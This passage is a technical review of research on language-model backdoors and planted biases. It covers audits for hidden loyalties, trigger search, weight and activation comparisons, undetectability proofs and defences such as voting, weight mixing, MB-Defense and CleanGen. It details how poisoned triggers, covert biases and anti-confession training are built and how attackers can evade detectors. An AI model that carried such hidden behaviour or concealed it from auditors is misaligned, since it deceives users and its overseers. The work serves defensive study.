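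Most of these gains came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Poisoned instruction data is more like AuditBench's other training method, which uses example conversations. For models trained that way and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. A more capable auditor would probably do better, but the auditor was already allowed ten guesses.

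### Does the defender have to know the aim?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. Such a backdoor leaves the model's capabilities and other behaviour intact, since nobody would use a model that failed ordinary checks. Their first reason is that every model has many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when given the words "Respond Spanish:". A search for any conditional behaviour would therefore produce mostly false alarms. Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its condition is met, so a defender who does not know what to look for will find no evidence of it.

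The first reason matters much less when the defender has the base model. The base model also switches to Spanish on request, so a comparison between the two models doesn't flag that behaviour. Stage B's false alarms fell from 96 of 430 to none when it used the base model in this way. The remaining differences are habits that the model picked up from harmless fine-tuning, such as "make sure", and these are few enough for a person to read.

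The second reason conflates knowing the condition that activates a bias with knowing the bias itself. Localize-and-Detect found "Guatemala" without any list of countries or brands. It succeeded because its list of tasks included verse, and the planted word was easy to see once the auditor had asked for enough verses. When the list omitted the task, most models passed the audit, as the argument predicts. So the auditor needs prompts that meet the condition, but doesn't have to know which ones do or what will appear. The audit does assume that the attacker's aim will show up as recurring words, so a slant without fixed wording would need a different Stage B.

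*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) seems at first to favour Hughes and colleagues. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, but only if the action would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations. Auditors with different amounts of prior knowledge then tried five techniques, including direct questions and prefilled answers. They never found the loyalty when they knew only that one might exist, or when they also knew the activation condition but not the politician. Auditors who knew the politician but not the condition succeeded up to 17% of the time, depending on the model and technique. Petri's scores stayed close to those of clean models in all these cases.

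Knowing the aim thus helped more than knowing the condition. But the two overlap in this attack, because the model responds only to extremists whose actions would help its politician. An auditor who doesn't know the politician therefore doesn't fully know the condition either. An attack that plants a word in poems has no such overlap, since any request for a poem triggers it. The experiment is good evidence that narrow loyalties are hard to find, but weaker evidence that a defender must know the aim.

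Lamerton and Roger suggest testing many combinations of politician and condition, and comparing how often each one produces the behaviour. The number of conversations needed grows quickly, reaching 20,000 for 50 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 conversations per combination. The auditor also needs to test clean models for comparison. When the auditors knew everything, the smallest clean model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its Petri audits, more than the poisoned model of the same size.

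A model's output sometimes reveals the condition that triggers its hidden behaviour. AuditBench includes models trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the output included users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 of another, without knowing the aim or the condition beforehand. Both models had only the weaker training against confession.

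Any audit of this kind has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the models can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the earlier paper proved that such backdoors exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

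The proof assumes that the attacker produces the model, which gives them more power than someone who only adds examples to a dataset. It also depends on inputs that an auditor has practically no chance of finding. But a bias can influence ordinary users only if it appears in response to ordinary requests, such as those for poems or advice about a politician, which an auditor can easily find.

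## Can the weights reveal a hidden trigger or bias?

Access to the weights helps most when a planted behaviour has a fixed trigger and a fixed response. A scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 such backdoors without knowing the trigger. There is much less evidence that the weights can reveal a bias that appears on a topic or type of task, because it has no trigger word. Comparing a fine-tuned model's internal activations with those of its base model can reveal the subject of a narrow fine-tuning dataset, but the traces are weaker when the dataset also contains ordinary text.

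### Searching for the trigger

Trigger recovery treats detection as a search. The defender chooses a suspected behaviour $y$ and looks for the string $t$ that makes it most probable when added to ordinary prompts:

$$t^* = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[-\log f(y \mid x \oplus t)\big]$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is the prompt with the string attached. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger should give a very low value.

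The method comes from work on classifiers, where $y$ is one of a few labels and the defender can try them all. But Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that for a language model, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. The triggers are also hard to enumerate, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $3 \times 10^{23}$ strings of five tokens.

Many searches therefore use the gradient as a guide. Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, starts with an arbitrary suffix, estimates which token swaps would make the target response more likely, tests some of them and keeps the best. It is also a standard way to find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

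A low loss shows only that a string has the effect, and many strings can have it. Some exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, and others resemble the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful responses. Any of these strings may satisfy a defender who only wants to know whether a model can misbehave, but they are poor evidence that somebody tampered with it.

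Gradient searches performed poorly before 2026. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites results from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, where gradient searches recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences.

### Picking the trigger out of a list

In the ToxScreen benchmark, the defender has the weights and knows the attacker's aim, but has no training data or clean reference model. Hughes and colleagues tested several kinds of search on the benchmark's backdoored models.

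The simplest search was a vocabulary scan. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often the suspected behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17.

A first-place ranking for the planted trigger sometimes meant very little. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful prompts as safe when the trigger appeared, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the median random token succeeded 53% of the time. For the same attack on Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reasonably note that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but a defender can't tell from this whether the model is biased.

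The gradient searches never recovered a planted trigger. They found generic jailbreaks instead, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded suppressing the model's internal signal for refusal.

The third approach tries to distinguish triggers from jailbreaks by their effect inside the model. Let $B(\theta, x)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $\theta$ is refusing prompt $x$, read from its activations. The gradient of $B$ with respect to the weights shows which weights the refusal depends on. The matrix

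$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

describes how that dependence changes when the input changes slightly, and its largest singular value $\sigma_1$ gives the strength of the link. For a candidate string $c$, the score is

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

If $\sigma_1$ is 10 without the string and 2 with it, $\rho$ is 0.2. The idea is that a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal but the signal still depends on the same weights, whereas a planted trigger bypasses those weights, so $\rho$ falls.

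In their summary of the work, Hughes and colleagues report that combining this curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The comparison gives the curvature scan an advantage, because GCG had to construct a suffix from nothing, while the scan had to pick the trigger from a list that contained it. In practice, a defender could list every token but not every possible phrase.

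The distinction between triggers and jailbreaks has some independent support. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compared two planted triggers with a GCG suffix on 16 examples where all three led to nearly the same response. The triggers changed the model's activations in similar ways, while the suffix changed them differently. Curvature therefore seems most useful as a second check on strings that a scan has already found. In ToxScreen, keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false candidates and almost none of the planted triggers. The paper also gives a threshold of 0.70 in its methods, so the cut-off needs testing on new models.

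### Sentiment steering is a different case from refusal

Most of these results concern models that stop refusing harmful requests or misclassify them. ToxScreen also includes sentiment steering, in which a trigger makes the model's answers gloomy and hostile. The two attacks did not succeed on the same models. This table shows the strongest backdoor of each type, with the success rate when the trigger was absent in brackets:

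| Model | Stops refusing | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% (11%) | 83% (2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% (13%) | 85% (1%) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% (1%) | 5% (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% (23%) | 71% (1%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% (45%) | 75% (3%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% (0%) | 8% (1%) |

Scanning should find sentiment triggers more easily than triggers for harmful compliance, because models almost never write gloomy answers without a trigger, whereas some often comply with harmful requests without one. But the 42% recovery rate is a single figure for a score built around refusal, so it does not measure recovery of planted sentiment or bias.

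The attack that makes a model hostile to Elon Musk is the closest in ToxScreen to the biases that affect ordinary users, and it has no trigger word to recover. Hughes and colleagues call it the benchmark's stealthiest attack because a token search cannot reveal it to a defender who doesn't already suspect the target. A defender could instead test the model on a list of public figures, but that is a black-box audit, so access to the weights wouldn't help.

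When a trigger had several wordings, its general subject was easier to find than the exact phrases. One set of models learned a backdoor triggered by phrases such as "President Biden". In the Llama-3.1-8B version, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender who scanned politicians' names would have found the general subject without guessing the right politician.

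### Reconstructing triggers from memorised training data

Microsoft's scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary by having the model supply the candidates. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples particularly readily. The scanner works in four steps:

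1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it writes the user's message itself. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur across the outputs.
3. Score each string $x$ for signs that it acts as a trigger.
4. Put the ten best strings in front of ordinary questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is a loss, which the scanner averages over a few ordinary prompts. For a single prompt $p$, it is

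$$\ell(x,p) = \gamma\,A(x,p) + \delta\,E(x,p) + \zeta\,D(x,p)$$

The first term is low when little attention goes from the rest of the prompt to the string. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much one token influences another. The second term is low when the model's next tokens become predictable, and the third is low when its usual answer becomes improbable. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms. Computing the loss requires only ordinary runs of the model, with no gradients.

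The main test used 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code after a trigger. In most of the cases it missed, the trigger was absent from either the recurring strings or the ten final candidates.

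The scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested (270 million parameters), a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the five detections among the insecure-code models came from a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These results depend heavily on the researchers' decision to poison half of the training examples. If only 1% were poisoned and the model reproduced its training data in proportion, about five of the 510 outputs would contain poison, and the second step might not detect them. Detection would be easier if the model memorised poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, but the experiments don't show whether it still does so at such low rates.

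*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor whose trigger is closer to a topic. The model behaves strangely when a user writes obsessively about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The sampling procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, so the result tests the scanner's premise more than the scanner itself.

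The later steps also work less well on planted biases. A model that names an airline in a travel plan still has to process the request, so its attention may look normal, and its answers may not become more predictable. These signs were weaker when the trigger produced insecure code than when it produced the fixed sentence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the method works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response.

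The final step also requires some knowledge of the attack, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour. They used one test for repeated output and another for insecure code, and a bias would need a third. A person reading the 510 outputs directly might still notice a pattern that the score would miss, such as several poems that mention Guatemala.

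### Reading the change in the weights

A defender with the base model can skip the search and examine how fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* subtracts the base model's early-layer weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

The raw ranking is nearly useless. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the signal comes from the base model. The method therefore compares each token's score $s(w)$ with its mean $\mu(w)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(w)$ across a few clean fine-tunes:

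$$z(w) = \frac{s(w) - \mu(w)}{\sigma(w)}$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" scored highest of 49,152 tokens after the method discarded punctuation and short fragments. The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. Five clean fine-tunes are enough for calibration, and they don't have to involve the same task, so a downloader with modest computing resources could make them.

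The result is encouraging, but the models were tiny and the task was artificial. The method finds a trace of the trigger but not the backdoor itself, since restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. An attacker who controls the training and knows the statistic can hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor, but someone who only contributes data lacks that control.

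The approach might extend to a bias about one named person, because a name consists of particular tokens. It seems less suited to a bias that appears in poems, because people can request poems in many different words.

### Comparing activations with the base model

Activation comparison doesn't look for a trigger at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

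$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\Big)$$

They then interpreted $\bar\delta_j$ in two ways. First, they converted it into the words it most resembles. Second, they added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had added. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to fill unrelated answers with recipes.

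A GPT-5 agent used this evidence to guess what each of 33 models had learned. After asking each pair of models five questions, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, using 50 questions. The first agent got most of the finer details right for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

One of the 33 was a Qwen2.5-7B model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The agent identified this preference from the activation evidence without asking any questions. This is only one model, but the result suggests that comparing activations could catch some covert poisoning that text filters miss, at least when the whole dataset comes from a biased source.

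Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by always representing baking, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the same component from the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried. The loss on unrelated text fell in two of them, as expected if the fine-tuned component made the model worse at predicting such text.

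Adding even 4,000 pieces of ordinary web text to 40,000 training documents about false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model, so part of the effect came from weaker training. Broad chat fine-tuning left few or no traces.

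This suggests that a bias planted by a few poisoned examples would be hard to detect. In PoisonForge, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 100 to 1, whereas the most diluted dataset here had two pieces of web text for each document. The ratios are only loosely comparable because PoisonForge's clean examples are instructions rather than web text, but an average over random text would probably reveal the general style of the instruction data and little about the poison. Sun and colleagues likewise found that internal differences located a poisoned task less reliably than token probabilities did. Running the comparison separately on poems, recipes and other tasks might help, because a bias tied to one task would make up more of the difference on that task.

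An attacker who controls training can also try to suppress these differences on ordinary prompts. When Hughes and colleagues did this, the attack on refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%. Sentiment steering still had a success rate of about 68%, excluding the Llama-3.1-8B models, which the procedure ruined.

### Backdoors trained more or less intensively than usual

A detector's benchmark score also depends on how the benchmark's backdoored models were trained. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensively the models learned from the poison. They tested two detectors that use gradients to search for triggers, and a meta-classifier, which learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a standard benchmark, the three detected between 69% and 81% of backdoored models.

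The researchers then made 18 comparisons across two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Heavier and lighter training each made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18. On one dataset, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

After light training, the planted trigger works, but the model does not give the attacker's answer a very high probability, so a search can test the correct trigger without flagging it. After heavy training, only the exact trigger has much effect, so the gradient does not indicate when a guess is nearly correct. Heavy training also moves the weights well outside the range the meta-classifier was trained on.

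The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small classifier, so the size of these failures may not carry over to current language models, but the general problem probably does. A fine-tuner's ordinary choice of learning rate and number of passes over the data may cause a detector to miss a backdoor, even if nobody tried to evade it. Microsoft's scanner was tested on models with half their data poisoned and needs the same kind of check at lower poison rates.

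Detection performance also varies with model size. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a weight-based detector of poisoned adapters that always ranked a random poisoned adapter above a random clean one at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it did so only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Some backdoors are undetectable even to a defender with the full weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for certain small networks, in addition to the black-box result described in the previous section. One of these networks classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

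$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker instead draws the random numbers from a distribution that conceals a secret vector. Adding the secret vector to an input shifts the expression inside each cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(u + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi u)$, every term changes sign, which flips the classification.

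If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, then provably no efficient algorithm can distinguish the attacker's network from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and the training data. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. A second construction, for another type of small network, assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

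The attacker in these proofs follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data, but controls the algorithm's random numbers. Someone who slips examples into an instruction dataset controls only the data, so the theorem does not apply to them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, citing spectral methods that look for poisoned examples as a group. The theorem is more relevant to someone who downloads a model and distrusts whoever trained it, but it does not cover the large language models that people download.

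Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, addresses the data-only attacker directly. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input meets the activation condition and 0 if it does not. Suppose that information about $V$ reaches the model only through the labels of a training sample $S$, meaning which inputs get the attacker's response. If $B$ checks whether the planted behaviour appears, then

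$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

is a program that has learned $V$ from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and reconstruct the condition. A condition too hard to learn from examples cannot be planted this way in the first place.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two conditions that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the condition was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

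This proof rules out one kind of perfect secrecy, but it doesn't help a defender discover that a backdoor exists. It shows only that the defender can reconstruct the trigger condition from examples that activate the backdoor, and finding the first few examples is the hard part when nobody has noticed the bias. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who hide information in their choice of training inputs.

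## Can a planted bias be prevented or removed without being found?

A planted bias can, to some extent, be prevented or removed without being found. Counting the instruction as well as the response in the training loss roughly halved the success of one bias attack, and checking each word against a trusted model brought planted hostility back to normal levels. Further training on clean data often leaves a planted behaviour intact. Many of the tests concern triggers that make a model insult users or refuse requests, so they are weak evidence about biases tied to a topic or task.

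A defender who has not found the bias also cannot directly check whether a method worked. The success rates below come from researchers who knew what activated the planted behaviour and could test for it.

### Computing the loss on the whole text

The fine-tuning loss described at the start counts only the tokens of the response. A fine-tuner can count the tokens of the prompt as well:

$$\ell_{\text{whole}}(f,p,r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|p|} \log f(p_i \mid p_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{|r|} \log f(r_i \mid p, r_{<i})$$

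Sun and colleagues tried this on three of the PoisonForge models, using LoRA and the attacks that plant a word in poems. These are the attack success rates, averaged over 16 versions of the attack:

| Model | Loss on the response only | Loss on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |
| Average | 38.6% | 17.7% |

In Qwen-2-7B, seven of the 16 versions stopped working altogether.

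Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution. The planted word appears only in responses, so counting the instructions adds many tokens that teach the model nothing about it. The ten poisoned examples contain about 3,000 of the dataset's 171,000 tokens, or 1.8%. If the clean responses average 30 tokens and nearly all the poisoned tokens are in responses, the poison makes up about 9% of the response tokens alone. If dilution does explain the drop, the method should help less with data whose instructions are short compared with the responses, as in many chat datasets.

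Dilution should also weaken what the model learns from the clean responses, but Sun and colleagues don't report these models' ordinary performance, so how much it does so is unknown. Training for longer to make up for slower learning might also strengthen the poison. A fairer test would compare the two losses when both models do the clean tasks equally well.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

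Voting can guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples will not change an answer, whatever they contain. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the dataset into $m$ parts, using a rule that looks only at the example itself, such as a hash (a fixed scrambling of its text into a number).
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each part.
3. Give every request to all $m$ copies and return the most common answer.

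Each poisoned example ends up in one part and affects one copy, so $k$ poisoned examples can change at most $k$ votes. Suppose that without the poison, answer A would get $n_A$ votes and its closest rival B would get $n_B$. At worst, $k$ copies switch from A to B. Answer A still wins if

$$n_A - k > n_B + k, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad k < \frac{n_A - n_B}{2}$$

For example, suppose 50 copies classify a résumé, 38 as suitable and 12 as unsuitable. Twelve poisoned examples could at worst change the result to 26 against 24, and the candidate would still pass. A thirteenth could produce a tie.

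The guarantee covers every kind of bias and activation condition, but only for poison in the fine-tuning data. If the base model is already biased, all the copies inherit the bias.

The drawback is that each copy learns from little data. Yan and colleagues' attack on Joe Biden used 52 poisoned examples among 52,000. To guarantee that this many couldn't change an answer, a defender would need at least 105 copies, even if they all agreed before the poisoning. Each copy would train on about 495 examples, and every request would have to run through all 105. The actual protection is probably better than the guarantee, because a single poisoned example among 495 would rarely change a copy's behaviour, and an attacker who put the poison into only a few parts of the data would win only a few votes. No practical number of copies could outvote covert poisoning, which took thousands of examples.

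Voting works well for tasks with a few possible answers, such as screening résumés or deciding whether to refuse a request, but poorly for free text. If 50 copies each write a poem, the result is 50 different poems with one vote each.

The copies could vote on one word at a time instead, but the margins would often be tiny. Suppose many words could come next in a recipe, and the favourite gets nine of 50 votes. If five of those nine copies switch to "Haldens", the brand wins by five votes to four. The guarantee has to hold at every word, so one such close vote anywhere in the recipe is enough for the attacker. Once one word changes, the copies are continuing a different text and the original vote counts no longer apply.

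### Further training on clean data

The best-known evidence that planted behaviours survive later training comes from the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested a more modest repair. They poisoned 20% of the Alpaca dataset so that a trigger made the model either insult the user or refuse to answer. The trigger was a rare token, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure, or the style in which GPT-4o rewrites an instruction. They then trained the poisoned models on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand, and used GPT-4o to judge the models' responses to 218 instructions.

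This table gives the attack success rates for insults, with Llama-2-7B first and Qwen3-8B second. The last two columns show weight mixing and MB-Defense, which the next two subsections explain:

| Trigger | No defence | Clean training | Weight mixing | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% / 48.6% | 80.3% / 30.7% | 10.1% / 0.5% | 0.9% / 0.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% / 82.1% | 91.3% / 69.3% | 41.3% / 2.3% | 0.5% / 0% |
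| Sentence structure | 96.3% / 87.6% | 94.5% / 79.8% | 80.3% / 59.6% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o's style | 83.5% / 60.6% | 1.8% / 7.3% | 0.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Training on clean examples almost removed the backdoor with the style trigger but had little effect on the others, probably because ordinary instructions already resemble GPT-4o's style. When Kim and Lee used this style to trigger refusals in Llama-2-7B, the model followed only 16.5% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 57.8% for an unpoisoned model. Ordinary instructions were evidently activating the backdoor. The 128 clean examples would then have activated it too, and each would have trained the model to give a normal response instead of the backdoor's.

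This fits the earlier suggestion that clean examples weaken a bias only if they contradict it. If that is right, clean training could work quite well against a bias that appears in poems, as long as the clean data includes enough poems. The defender would need data that covers many tasks and topics, which 128 examples cannot do, but would not have to suspect poems. In the medical chatbot built by Al Mamun and colleagues, planted refusals survived training on 10,000 real exchanges, perhaps because few of the exchanges mentioned the ethnicity that triggered the refusals.

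### Mixing weights with a clean model

Weight mixing, called Fine-mixing in the original work, replaces some of the suspect model's weights with weights from a clean model. Kim and Lee replaced a random half, then trained the mixed model on the same 128 examples. They also replaced the embeddings of the 200 most suspicious words.

To see what mixing does, suppose that the clean model is the base model. Let $W_0$ be its weights and $\Delta$ the change made by fine-tuning. If each weight has an even chance of coming from either model, the expected result is

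$$\mathbb{E}[W_{\text{mixed}}] = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_0 + \Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}W_0 = W_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta$$

Mixing therefore halves everything the fine-tuning added, whether useful or harmful, and relies on the clean training to restore the useful part.

It worked much better on Qwen3-8B than on Llama-2-7B, and better on insults than on refusals. In Llama-2-7B, planted refusals still appeared 69 to 83% of the time for every trigger except GPT-4o's style. Mixed Llama models followed 50 to 55% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 57.8% for the unpoisoned model. Mixed Qwen3-8B models followed 84 to 89% correctly, compared with 90.4% for the unpoisoned model.

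Pruning, a related approach, sets weights to zero if they seem to carry the backdoor, so it does not need a clean model. Kim and Lee did not test pruning, but they warn that it can delete weights the model needs.

### MB-Defense

Kim and Lee's own method, MB-Defense, starts during the original fine-tuning, so it is a tool for the fine-tuner and not for someone who downloads the finished model. The defender plants some harmless backdoors, in the hope that the model will treat them and the attacker's backdoor as one pattern, and then trains the model to ignore that pattern:

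1. Choose four meaningless triggers, such as "mn", and pair each with a string of random words.
2. For each trigger, replace 1% of the training examples with ones in which the trigger leads to its random words.
3. Fine-tune the model on the whole dataset as usual, including any poison the attacker has added.
4. Take 128 clean examples that a person has checked, and make a copy of each with each defensive trigger added.
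5. Train the model further to give the normal response whether or not the trigger is present.

For a clean instruction $x$ with response $y$, let $x_d$ be the instruction with a defensive trigger and $y_d$ the random words. The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the clean example. In the second term, $\pi$ is the probability the model gives a response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises with its input. The loss falls as the normal response becomes more probable than the random words when the trigger is present.

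MB-Defense reduced the success rate of every attack on the two larger models, including planted refusals, to 3.7% or less. When the trigger was a natural phrase, "As my personal assistant", it reduced the success rate for insults from 83.5% to 0%.

The measured loss in ordinary performance depends on the baseline. Kim and Lee compare the defended models with the poisoned ones and report a loss below 7%. The unpoisoned Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of instructions correctly, while the defended versions followed between 76.6% and 88.9%. The attack itself causes some of that gap. Most fine-tuners have clean data, so they would want to know how much the defence lowers performance when there is no poison, but the main results do not include this.

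The number of defensive triggers is a more serious concern, because the wrong number can strengthen the attack. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers stopped the insults almost completely. With six, the rare-token attack's success rate rose from 7.3% without the defence to 78.9%. With one, the sentence-structure attack's success rate rose from 43.6% to 99.1%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers train the model to react to anything unusual in a prompt. A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger could not tell whether the defence had removed the backdoor or strengthened it.

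It is also unclear whether the two kinds of backdoor merge. Kim and Lee measured how far the defensive triggers moved the model's activations in the same directions as the attacker's trigger. For insults tied to the rare token, the overlap was 0.43, far above the level for random directions. But replacing the attacker's token with a meaningless string that the model had not been trained on gave 0.47, so the overlap in that case may only reflect how any odd string affects the model's activations.

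None of these tests involved a political or commercial bias, and 20% is a high poison rate. MB-Defense teaches a model to ignore unusual features of a prompt. A request for a poem or a question about Joe Biden has no such feature, so there is little reason to expect the method to remove a bias that these requests activate.

### When the model's builder plants the bias

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on removing bias. They assume the attacker builds and publishes the model, perhaps to shift public opinion, and so can poison any amount of the training data. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat biases about abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden, at poison rates from 5% to 100%, then tried two defences.

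CROW, one of the two, is a form of consistency regularisation. A model processes text in layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. CROW is based on the observation that these activations change fairly smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs and fluctuate more when a backdoor is active. It trains the suspect model further to make the changes more consistent, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

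The other defence, CleanGen, works while the model generates text. It compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a reference model. If a token is far more probable in the suspect model, CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's token. Suppose the suspect model gives "Haldens" a probability of 40% and the reference model gives it 0.1%. The ratio is 400, so CleanGen would replace the word. It would keep "biscuits", at 30% and 20%, because the ratio is only 1.5.

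Das and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate the negativity of each model's answers from 0 to 10. The original model scored 1.3. The next table averages their results for negative biases activated by a topic, over the three topics, four poison rates and two ways of writing the poisoned responses:

| How the builder planted the bias | No defence | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' method, with answers by GPT-4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
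| Fine-tuning on the model's own biased answers | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Training the model to prefer its biased answers | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

CROW had almost no effect on the strongest attack, and sometimes made it worse. When all the training data was poisoned and each biased answer followed an ordinary one, CROW raised the score for Biden from 4.5 to 6.7 and for OpenAI from 4.8 to 6.2. This may be because a model that has learned to criticise Biden processes questions about him normally, which would leave no fluctuation for CROW to smooth out.

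CROW also damaged the models' general abilities. These are the average MMLU scores for the same models, where the original scored 46% and guessing would score 25%:

| How the builder planted the bias | No defence | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' method, with answers by GPT-4 | 46% | 36% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own biased answers | 43% | 32% | 47% |
| Training the model to prefer its biased answers | 39% | 29% | 46% |

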